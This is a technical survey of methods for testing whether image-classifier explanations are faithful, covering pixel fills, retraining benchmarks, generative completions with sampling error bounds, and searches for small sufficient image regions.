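The high score is correct if we want to know how often the label would stay the same among realistic photographs containing this wolf, but misleading if we want to know which pixels the classifier uses. *Back to the Baseline* addresses the second question and argues that a fill should look familiar to the classifier but not depend on the photograph. Its method searches for an image that produces only zeros in the classifier's second-to-last layer, so the last layer has nothing useful to base a label on.

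Even a perfect inpainter produces only one of many plausible completions at a time, so we can't determine from a single inpainted image how often the classifier would give the same label.

### Retraining the classifier

We can also train the classifier on filled images instead of making those images look normal. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New copies of ResNet-50 trained on altered images reached 63.5% on such images. So most of the drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar to the classifier, not from the missing information.

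Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), applies this to explanations. It uses an attribution map to choose the most important pixels of every training and test image and replaces them with the average colour. It then trains a new classifier from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map.

One test of this used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Removing features in that order made accuracy fall quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining accuracy didn't fall until all the useless features were gone.

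Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting. The bigger problem, which they acknowledge, is that the new classifier differs from the one we wanted to explain. A network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing learns to use scattered pixels in ways that the original never did. ROAR therefore tests whether information about the true label remains in the image, not whether the original classifier would keep its label.

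ROAR also gives some maps better scores for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the classifier. This is probably because a blurred map removes pixels in solid blocks, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained classifiers had an accuracy of 71% when half the pixels were missing at random, but 28% when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

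### Filling from the neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, avoid retraining by making the fill harder to notice. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from the eight pixels around it:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

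If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the computer solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

Another reason Rong and colleagues disguised the fill is that the shape of a visible mask can itself reveal the label. To test the disguise, they trained a small network to spot the filled pixels. It was almost never wrong when the fill was a constant colour, but it made far more mistakes with the neighbour averages.

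Evaluating one explanation method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. The original classifier also gave much the same ranking of explanation methods as retrained classifiers did, so Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. However, both ROAD and ROAR tend to give blurred maps better scores. Song and colleagues found this in 78 of 81 comparisons.

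I also expect neighbour averages to work much better for scattered gaps than for most sufficiency tests. If we reveal only a beak, nearly every pixel is missing, and the equations can only spread the colours at the edge of the beak across the frame, which produces a smooth image that doesn't look like a photograph.

### Classifiers that accept missing patches

Some classifiers don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and records the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set that can be any size, so we can hide a patch by leaving out its token.

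Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. It usually kept its original label even with large parts of the image missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. They also trained a version with half the patches missing, and it behaved almost the same as the ordinary one, so an auditor can test the original classifier directly. For ResNet-50, training with blacked-out patches made a large difference. Training this way is reasonable for someone building a new classifier, but it doesn't help explain one already in use.

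Leaving out tokens works only for classifiers of this type. It is also coarse, because each token covers an entire patch. When the hidden region cut through a patch, Jain and colleagues dropped the whole patch, so they hid slightly more than they intended. Missing inputs may still bias a classifier that can accept them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that on two tables of medical data, a classifier's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse.

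### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues propose a remedy that needs much less computation, MCal, which corrects the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it classified the scan as "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

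They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each label before and after masking. If $p_k$ is the share of intact images that get label $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of masked images that get it, the bias is

$$\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The bias is zero when each label's share is the same for the masked images as for the intact ones. If a classifier labels half of the intact scans but 90% of the masked ones "healthy", and the rest "tumour", the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, because it is still zero if as many scans change from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour".

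MCal works on the classifier's raw scores, before they become confidences. It multiplies the list of scores $z$ by a table of numbers $W$ and adds a list $b$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose $W$ and $b$ using pairs of intact and masked images. They adjust the numbers until the corrected answer for each masked image is as close as possible to the original answer for the intact one. The brain scan data has four labels, so they need to fit only 20 numbers. The fitting problem has no false optima, so the search can start anywhere. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the same formula would need about a million numbers, and they warn that a correction with so many may fit its training examples but fail on new images.

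They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two of exam questions, and three of tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did when they fitted a separate correction for each fraction of the input hidden, but a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

On the brain scans, MCal also improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP explanations. The score was the drop in confidence when only the top-ranked patches were visible, and this drop was smaller for the corrected classifier.

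I don't think this shows that the explanations improved. MCal learns to recover the whole image's label from a masked image, so it should reduce the drop for many revealed sets, including badly chosen ones. A more convincing test would check whether the explanations also outperformed a random ranking by a larger margin than before.

### Does the fill reorder explanation methods?

Using a different fill can change how the methods rank as well as their scores, so it can affect which method researchers choose.

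Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 in two ways. One hid the most important pixels first, which tests necessity, and the other hid the least important first, which tests sufficiency. When they filled the hidden pixels with a constant and retrained the classifiers, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). When they used averages of neighbouring pixels instead, the correlation was 0.61.

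When the fill changed, one method, a version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image, went from last to first among four related methods in the necessity test. In the sufficiency test, the four methods ranked in the same order with both fills.

That stability may depend on retraining. In the sufficiency test, the correlation between method rankings from the original and retrained classifiers was only 0.09 with a constant fill, but 0.94 with neighbour averages. So the fill probably does change how methods rank on sufficiency when we test the original classifier, which is the one we want to explain.

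A poor fill can also make good and bad explanations look the same. Jain and colleagues hid the regions that LIME considered most important to ResNet-50, and the label changed about as often as when they hid random regions. When they repeated the test on the vision transformer by leaving out tokens, the LIME explanations for that model clearly did better than random ones.

Many methods also use a fill to build their maps, and the choice of that fill can affect the score. Agarwal and Nguyen tested a method that slides a patch across the image and records how much the classifier's confidence changes. On photographs of places, its deletion score with a grey patch was 0.256, worse than the 0.215 of a random map. With an inpainted patch, the score was 0.194, better than random.

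Some recent evaluations therefore use more than one fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for a newer type of image classifier, uses the average colour as its main fill, chosen in advance, and repeats the test with blur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares black, white, the darkest value in each scan, and removing patches from the transformer's computation.

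## How do generative models estimate the chance that the label would stay the same?

To estimate how often the label would stay the same, we generate many completions and count. This takes a conditional generative model, which receives the revealed part of an image, builds a whole image around it, and gives a different result each time it runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the revealed set and record the classifier's label for the original image.
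2. Draw $K$ completions from the generative model, using new random numbers for each.
3. Paste the original pixels back into the revealed set, because some image models slightly alter the pixels they receive.
4. Run the classifier on every completion.
5. Report the share of completions that keep the original label.

If the completions are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the score is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[f(z_k) = f(x)\right]$$

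Suppose we reveal a bird's wing and draw 100 completions, and the classifier labels 90 of them "bird". The score is 0.90, which estimates the probability used in the definition of sufficiency that tolerates some failures. The other common score is the average confidence in "bird" over the same 100 images, which we can compute without running the classifier again.

### How many completions does it take?

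Another batch of 100 completions might have given 86 or 93. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1, limits how far a batch is likely to stray. Let $p$ be the share that an unlimited supply of completions from the same generator would give. Then

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2Kt^2}$$

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

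$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2K}}$$

With 100 completions, the margin of error is the square root of 3.69/200, or about 0.14, so the score is 0.90 plus or minus 0.14. Halving the margin takes four times as many completions.

| Completions | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.61 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 738 | ±0.05 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 |

The size of the image doesn't appear in the formula, so a thumbnail and a large photograph need the same number.

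Hoeffding's margin has to hold for every possible $p$, so it is wider than necessary when the score is close to 0 or 1. If 90 of 100 completions keep the label, an exact calculation gives a range of about 0.82 to 0.95. An auditor who only wants to know whether the score exceeds 0.95 can stop much earlier if the first 59 completions all keep the label. If the true score were 0.95 or less, the chance of this happening would be at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.048.

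These margins apply only if we chose the revealed set before looking at the completions. If we score 1,000 revealed sets and pick the best, its score is probably somewhat too high by chance. The simplest remedy is to score that set again with new completions.

### An error that more completions can't remove

The margin measures our uncertainty about the generator's completions, but we want to know about real photographs that contain this wing. Let $P$ be the distribution of real completions, $Q$ the generator's distribution, and $A$ the set of completions that keep the label. The true score is $P(A)$, but even unlimited sampling from the generator would give us $Q(A)$.

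The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes:

$$d(P, Q) = \max_{B}\, |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

Since $A$ is one of the sets in that comparison, the generator can't shift the score by more than $d(P,Q)$. Adding the sampling error gives, with 95% confidence,

$$|\hat p - P(A)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2K}} + d(P, Q)$$

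More completions shrink only the first term. The same bound holds for the average confidence, which also lies between 0 and 1.

A made-up classifier labels an image "bird" if it detects a beak, or both a wing and sky. We reveal only the wing. In real completions, a beak is present with probability 0.9 and sky with probability 0.6, independently. Our generator produces typical bird photographs too often, so its probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9.

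| Hidden part contains | Real completions | Generated completions |
|---|---|---|
| Beak and sky | 0.540 | 0.891 |
| Beak, no sky | 0.360 | 0.099 |
| Sky, no beak | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| Neither | 0.040 | 0.001 |

The total variation distance is 0.351, which comes from the top row. The classifier's label changes only in the bottom row, so the true score is 0.96 and the generator's estimate is 0.999, an error of 0.039. A stricter classifier that needed a wing, a beak and sky would have a true score of 0.54 and an estimated score of 0.891, an error equal to the full distance of 0.351. The same generator can therefore be accurate enough for testing one classifier but not another.

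For photographs, nobody can calculate this distance, because we have only one real completion of a particular wing, the original photograph. A weaker check is to compare the completions with the originals over a large collection. If the generator were perfect, beaks and all other features would be equally common in both. A mismatch proves that the generator is wrong, but a wrong generator can also pass. An inpainter that had memorised the photographs and put every original back would do so, and it would also make every region look sufficient.

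### Too little variety

The bird generator's error raised the score, as such errors usually do. Explanations tend to highlight regions that strongly suggest the label, so the typical completion of such a region keeps the label. A generator with low diversity leaves out the rare completions that change it. For example, if the bird generator always included a beak, the wing would score 1. The same fault would lower the score for a region whose typical completion changes the label.

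A large sample makes this problem harder to notice. Ten thousand nearly identical completions give a margin of 0.014 around the wrong number.

The extreme case is an inpainter that returns only its most plausible completion. Suppose that 60% of the real completions of some region contain a beak and that the label depends on the beak alone. The most plausible completion has a beak, so the label stays the same in the test, just as it would if the figure were 99%. A completion drawn at random keeps the label 60% of the time. We learn little about one photograph from a single random draw, but if we average one draw per photograph over thousands of photographs, we get the correct average score for the collection. Averaging over the most plausible completions doesn't correct the error.

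Filling the gap with the average of all plausible contents doesn't work either. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows this for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total $s$ into a confidence, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the total is 0 for half of the completions and 4 for the other half. The confidences are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. If we fill in the average feature values, the total is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. The average fill overstates the confidence here, but would understate it if all the totals were negative.

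### Exact averages for small problems

For only a few combinations of classifier and distribution, we can calculate the average over all completions without drawing any. Khosravi and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for logistic regression with features that are independent within each label, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. If we can draw completions from the distribution, we can instead estimate the average from a sample and use Hoeffding's inequality to keep the error small with high probability.

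Wang and colleagues used a decision forest as their classifier, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They modelled the images with a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that calculates the probability of a whole image, or of any part of one, in a single pass. This combination let them compute the forest's average log-odds exactly for any revealed set. Log-odds express a confidence $c$ as $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 when $c$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1.

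Label agreement was still too hard to compute exactly, so it was estimated by drawing 10,000 completions from the circuit for each revealed set, which took about a second.

They tested this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 5s. For each of 50 images, they compared an anchor with sets of pixels chosen to maximize the average log-odds under the circuit.

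| Revealed set | Average share of completions that keep the label |
|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.66 |
| Same number of pixels, chosen with the circuit | 0.86 |
| 10 pixels, chosen with the circuit | 0.99 |
| 20 pixels, chosen with the circuit | 1.00 |

The anchors should have reached 0.95, the threshold Wang and colleagues set. The anchors algorithm measures precision on its own altered images, and the rules it found were less precise on the circuit's more realistic ones. The comparison favours the other pixels, because the circuit both guided their selection and supplied the completions used to test them. But the anchors' shortfall of 0.29 is far larger than the sampling error.

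Anchors did much better on census records than on the digits. With about two of the 11 features revealed, the label stayed the same for 98% of completions, compared with 97% for sets of about the same size chosen with the circuit. So the worse results on the digits may be due more to how the anchors algorithm alters images than to the idea of an anchor.

Wang and colleagues also used the census records to measure how many extra features it takes to guarantee the label. On average, the smallest set that kept the label for all possible values of the other features had 4.3 features. Two features were enough to keep the label for 95% of completions.

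### Searching with generated fills

For colour photographs, researchers have used neural networks that can generate completions but don't provide exact probabilities. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used one of these networks, an inpainter, to look for the smallest region that keeps a classifier confident when the inpainter fills in everything else. They called the method FIDO because it fills in the "dropout region", the pixels it hides.

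FIDO gives every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5. In each round, it draws several random revealed sets using these probabilities, fills in the rest of each image and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the probabilities to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \lambda\,|S|\right]$$

Here $c$ is the confidence in the original label after filling, $|S|$ is the number of revealed pixels, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per pixel, usually 0.001. At that value, revealing another 500 pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by more than 0.5, for example by raising the confidence from 0.50 to above 0.62. A search takes 300 rounds, or about a minute for one image.

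Chang and colleagues also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose replacement makes the classifier stop predicting the label. This search produced more stray marks outside the object. They suspect this is because ImageNet has 999 other labels, which makes it much easier to lose the right label by accident than to keep it.

To compare fills, they drew the smallest rectangle around the region FIDO found, cropped the image to it, enlarged the crop to full size and ran the classifier again. The score is the logarithm of the rectangle's share of the image (counting anything below 5% as 5%) minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, so a lower score is better. Because this test doesn't use an inpainter, it gives no automatic advantage to regions found with one.

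| How the rectangle was found | Score over 50,000 images |
|---|---|
| FIDO, with the strongest inpainter (CA-GAN) | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method, without an inpainter | 0.076 |
| Rectangles drawn by people around the object | 0.392 |
| FIDO, with a weaker generative model | 0.433 |
| FIDO, with blur | 0.766 |
| FIDO, with the average colour | 0.836 |
| The whole image | 1.029 |

FIDO did much better with a good inpainter, but the older method did nearly as well without one. With the weaker generative model, Chang and colleagues used the average output instead of random samples because it worked better, so the fills had the same defect as the average fill in the logistic regression example.

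FIDO located objects less accurately than a rectangle placed in the centre of every image. Its rectangles missed the ones drawn by people in 57.0% of images, compared with 46.9% for the centred rectangle. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO also picks out useful context and need not cover the whole object. This is fair, because a region can be enough for the label without outlining the object.

A bigger worry is that some of FIDO's small regions may look sufficient only because the fill repeated the evidence in them. FIDO's fill came from CA-GAN, also known as DeepFill-v1, which later painted feathers and beaks around the birds in Agarwal and Nguyen's images. The cropping test catches some of these cases because the classifier sees no fill, but a rectangle around scattered pixels also contains many that FIDO had hidden.

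FIDO's final map gives the probability that each pixel is revealed, not the probability that the label stays the same. During the search, the inpainter fills in the hidden pixels only once for each random revealed set. To get a sufficiency score, we would have to keep one revealed set fixed and draw new completions for it.

### Drawing conclusions from few fills

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) worked out what conclusions a small number of fills can support. They replace a region and keep the rest of the image, so they measure something closer to necessity than sufficiency, but their calculation is useful to anyone who samples fills.

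Their main test draws $K$ fills for a region and counts how many give a confidence at least as high as the original image does. If that number is $n$, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + n}{K + 1}$$

If 2 out of 99 fills do as well as the original, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03, and the original contents of the region probably matter. With only five fills, the p-value can't go below 1/6. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 fills.

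Burns and colleagues thought that thousands of fills per region would take too much computation with a deep inpainter, so they also designed a test that needs only one. If a region makes no difference, replacing it should raise the classifier's confidence as often as it lowers it. The number of large rises therefore gives an estimate of how many large drops are due to chance. If 40 regions show a drop of at least 0.2 and one shows a rise of at least 0.2, the estimated share of false findings among the 40 is (1 + 1)/40, or 5%. This estimate applies to the list as a whole, and any particular region on it may still be a false finding. The formal guarantee also requires the regions' results to be independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring parts of a photograph.

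In one photograph of two impalas, LIME highlighted the animal on the left, while the one-fill test picked the one on the right. Nobody could have told from the two maps alone which was correct, but replacing the right-hand impala greatly reduced the classifier's confidence in "impala", while replacing the left-hand one hardly changed it.

### Inpainting as a test of attribution maps

Several metrics from 2024 and 2025 use inpainters to score existing attribution maps. Each makes one fill per mask and steers it towards a particular kind of content, rather than sampling the range of plausible completions. This affects what the score means.

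Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, fill hidden regions with content that resembles healthy tissue. They used microscope images of lymph nodes and a classifier that detects tumours with 98.6% accuracy. Their inpainter is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing random noise step by step. They trained it only on tissue without tumours. They then hid the regions that a map marked as important, in four stages, and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence in "tumour" fell.

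Afshar and colleagues compared the filled images with the originals using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. After the first stage, the difference was 0.038 with the inpainter, 0.070 with blur and 0.111 with black. Low scores suggest that the filled images still look natural, but an inpainter that put the tumour back would get the lowest score.

They also ranked seven attribution methods by how well their maps overlapped with tumour outlines, and checked whether the metric gave the same ranking. The metric put five of the seven in the right place (71%), compared with three for the best of the other fills. This evidence is weaker than the 71% suggests, because five of the methods were nearly tied, with overlaps between 0.644 and 0.648. We also don't know whether the classifier relied on the whole tumour.

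Still, an inpainter that can't draw tumours would be useful in a sufficiency test. If we reveal a small piece of tissue, surround it with generated healthy tissue, and still get the label "tumour", the evidence probably didn't come from the fill, so this avoids the problem of the stray beaks. However, the score no longer reflects realistic completions, since a piece of tumour often has more tumour next to it.

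Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, made a similar choice for ordinary photographs. They used images in which people had outlined the parts of each object, and replaced parts using MI-GAN, a fast inpainter that isn't a diffusion model. They wanted background where the parts had been, so they rejected two other inpainters, LaMa and ZITS, which restored the parts. An auditor who wanted realistic completions might have rejected MI-GAN for filling the gaps with background.

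One of their scores is close to a sufficiency test. It replaces the parts that a map ranks as least important and counts how often the label stays the same. For a standard vision transformer, seven of the eight variants of attribution methods scored between 98.9% and 99.5%, and the eighth scored 87.1%. The test can identify a bad method but hardly separates the others, probably because so much of the image stays visible, including the background and the most important parts of the object. The same seven were further apart on the deletion check, where they scored between 78.7% and 83.2%.

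In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that follows written prompts, to repaint the patches an explanation map ranks highest. The prompt names the classifier's second choice of label for the image, and the map scores better if the classifier's label changes to that choice. They repaint 10% to 50% of the image and stop there because, with more space, the model often just adds a second object.

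The approach needs an image model that can generate pictures of the rival label. Cohen and colleagues generated 20 pictures for every ImageNet label and kept only the labels for which the classifier recognised at least half of the pictures. For ResNet-50, that left 661 of the 1,000 labels.

One experiment tested whether each metric distinguished real attribution maps from random ones. It rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average gap in score between the real maps and a random map.

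| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The advantage is clear for VGG and AlexNet, small for ResNet-50, and absent for the vision transformer, where blur did slightly better. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring rule. When the label changes, the amount of credit depends on a second map, which the same attribution method produces for the repainted image. The method's explanation of the changed label can therefore raise or lower its own score.

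Cohen and colleagues also showed 22 people pairs of maps in cases where their metric and an older one gave different maps the best score. Over 656 choices, people strongly preferred the map that the new metric scored best. But they were choosing the map that best suited the image and its label, and a classifier can rely on regions that people would never pick.

This metric repaints the important patches, so it measures how easily the label can be changed once they are gone. The reverse test could reveal a region and paint the rival everywhere else. If the label stayed the same, the region would have passed a much harder test than random completions provide. If the label changed, we would learn less, because the rival might just be more prominent.

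### Describing the hidden part before drawing it

Image models often fill a gap with only a narrow range of content. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, November 2026) uses a language model to generate the alternatives instead.

The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the masked image but not the label or the hidden pixels. It lists one to five scenarios for what the hidden part might contain, with a probability for each. A program then draws five scenarios at random according to these probabilities, so a likely scenario can come up more than once. For each draw, the language model writes a short caption, and an image model, FLUX.2 Klein, fills in the hidden part to match. The program keeps every visible pixel unchanged.

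Vashurin and colleagues hid 10%, 50% or all of the rectangle around the object in 499 ImageNet photographs and generated completions of the hidden areas. They ran the 7,485 completions through 20 copies of ResNet-50 that they had trained separately.

They were measuring predictive uncertainty, specifically how much of it would disappear if somebody revealed the hidden part. They call this "specification uncertainty". Let $q_k$ be the classifier's list of confidences for completion $k$, and $\bar q$ the average of these lists. For one classifier, the estimate is

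$$H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(q_k), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the classifier assigns all its probability to one label and large when it spreads the probability over many. The difference is large when the classifier confidently predicts different labels for different completions.

Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier's confidence in "bird" is 0.9 for four completions and 0.1 for the fifth. The average confidence is 0.74, which gives an entropy of 0.573. Each completion's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, and the specification uncertainty is the difference, 0.248. If all five completions gave 0.9, the specification uncertainty would be zero.

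Specification uncertainty would also be zero if all five completions gave "bird" a probability of 0.1. If the original label was "bird", none of the completions would keep it, so the revealed set's sufficiency score would be 0. Low specification uncertainty therefore can't establish that a region is enough, because it measures whether the completions agree with each other, not whether they agree with the original image. But we can compute a sufficiency score from the same completions and classifier outputs by counting how many completions keep the original label.

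The evidence so far concerns uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues checked how often each uncertainty measure was higher for a more heavily masked image than for a lightly masked one, where guessing would score 0.50. When they compared 50% masks with 10% masks, specification uncertainty scored 0.80 and the classifiers' total uncertainty scored 0.65. For 100% and 10% masks, the scores were 0.93 and 0.90. So the completions disagree more when more of the object is missing, as they should. These results don't show whether the language model's probabilities are right, and a sufficiency score depends on them directly.

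They acknowledge that the estimates depend on which completions the generator makes likely. Too little variety makes specification uncertainty too low, and implausible scenarios make it too high. A list of at most five scenarios will also tend to leave out rare ones, and drawing more completions from the same list won't add them. In a separate experiment on questions about images, they used a plain inpainter without a language model, and specification uncertainty was again the best of their measures for detecting larger masks. They didn't compare the two approaches on the same masks, so we don't know whether the scenarios produce a more accurate range of completions.

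Their masks also covered the object and left the background visible, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when most of the image is hidden. Given only a wing, the language model would probably propose various birds, and the wing's score would then include the effect of the generated beaks on the classifier.

An advantage of the list of scenarios over an ordinary inpainter is that people can read it and disagree with it. Suppose the list for the wing is "a perched bird" (0.7), "a stuffed toy" (0.2) and "a feathered hat" (0.1), and the label is still "bird" in 100%, 50% and 20% of their completions, respectively. The overall score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82. Someone who prefers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can recalculate it as 0.69 without generating more images.

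### What sampling costs

Evaluations in 2026 still often fill hidden pixels in just one simple way. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, a November 2026 comparison of attribution methods, replaces them with the average colour of the training images in both its insertion and deletion tests. The test in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* also uses only one masked image.

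Computing time is one likely reason. If each completion takes two seconds, the 738 completions needed for a margin of 0.05 take about 25 minutes for one revealed set. Repeating this at each of 100 steps along an insertion curve would take about 41 hours for one attribution map.

The area under the curve is an average over the steps, so it can be accurate even if the individual points are not. With eight independent completions at each of 100 steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.05 for the area. These 800 completions take about 27 minutes. Similarly, the five completions per image that Vashurin and colleagues drew are too few to score any one photograph accurately, but over 499 photographs they would give the average sufficiency score to within about 0.03, not counting the generator's own error.

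## How are small sufficient regions found, and what can be guaranteed about them?

The whole image always suffices, so the task is to find a small sufficient set. Trying every set would take too long. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 patches, so there are $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion, possible revealed sets. A computer that ran the classifier 1,000 times a second would need almost 18,000 years to test them all, even with only one fill per set.

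Practical searches test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of image parts, so they may miss the smallest sufficient one. Many instead look for any minimal sufficient set, which is one that contains no smaller sufficient set. Some guarantee only that removing any single part would make the set insufficient, although removing several at once might still leave a sufficient set.

This last case can arise with a fixed fill. Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" when we reveal three particular patches, another label when we reveal any two of them, and "bird" when we reveal only the first. A search that hides one patch at a time would stop at three and miss the single patch. This can't happen under the strict definition, where the label must stay the same for every completion, because removing patches from an insufficient set can't make it sufficient.

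### How hard is the search?

Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard under every common definition. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz, Barceló and colleagues proved this in 2020 for the strict definition, even when the classifier is a single decision tree.

Some definitions of sufficiency make the problem harder than others. Bassan, Eliav and Gur compared three of them for neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the hidden pixels are filled with fixed values, the smallest sufficient set is hard to find, but one run of the classifier can check whether a proposed set keeps the label. If the label has to stay the same under every small change to the hidden pixels, even checking one set is hard, because the check has to cover all of those changes. If the label has to stay the same for most completions, an exact check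 adds up the probabilities of all the completions that keep it.

Wäldchen and colleagues were the first to analyse this probabilistic version. They assumed yes-or-no inputs and a classifier made up of conditions that must all hold, each of which requires at least one of several inputs to have the right value. Even for these simple classifiers, the problem is hard for the class NP^PP, which includes searches where checking each candidate means solving a large counting problem. Sampling completions gives a quick approximate check, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets to search.

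Settling for a set close to the smallest doesn't make the problem much easier in theory. With $n$ features, the whole image is at most $n$ times as large as the smallest sufficient set (unless that set is empty), so simply returning the whole image guarantees a factor of $n$. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that, with a fixed fill or a distribution of completions, guaranteeing a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ is NP-hard for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

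Bassan, Huang and Katz showed that even finding just a minimal set for a single input, with some failures allowed, is NP-hard for neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. This holds even when the distribution is just a finite dataset. The problem becomes tractable for their averaged score, which is computed by revealing the same features in every input and so suits photographs poorly. With this score, hiding features one at a time leads to a minimal set in a reasonable number of steps for any classifier that runs quickly.

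These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network (unless all NP problems have fast solutions), but finding a small sufficient region may still be easy for a particular network and photograph.

### Hiding parts until the label changes

The most direct search starts with the whole image. We hide each part by itself, then permanently hide the one whose removal leaves the highest confidence. We repeat this with the remaining parts until hiding any one of them would take the confidence below a chosen threshold. Carter and colleagues introduced the best-known search of this type, sufficient input subsets (SIS), in 2019.

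With $n$ parts, this takes up to $n(n+1)/2$ runs of the classifier. That is 1,225 runs for 49 patches, but about 1.26 billion for the 50,176 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 image, so working with single pixels requires a shortcut.

One shortcut is to hide parts in groups. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting delta debugging, which programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the parts that cause the crash remain. *DD-CAM* shrinks the revealed parts of an image in the same way, but checks whether the label stays the same instead of whether the program still crashes. The search splits the revealed parts into two groups and hides each in turn. If the label stays the same with a group hidden, the search discards that group and starts again with the rest. If hiding either group changes the label, it splits the parts into smaller groups.

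Suppose we divide a photograph into six patches, showing sky, a beak, a branch, leaves, a wing and a tail, in that order. The classifier labels the image "bird" only if both the beak and the wing are revealed.

| Test | Revealed before the test | Hidden in the test | Still "bird"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | Sky, beak, branch | No |
| 2 | All six | Leaves, wing, tail | No |
| 3 | All six | Sky, beak | No |
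| 4 | All six | Branch, leaves | Yes, discard both |
| 5 | Sky, beak, wing, tail | Sky, beak | No |
| 6 | Sky, beak, wing, tail | Wing, tail | No |
| 7 | Sky, beak, wing, tail | Sky | Yes, discard |
| 8 | Beak, wing, tail | Beak, wing | No |
| 9 | Beak, wing, tail | Tail | Yes, discard |
| 10 | Beak, wing | Beak | No |
| 11 | Beak, wing | Wing | No |

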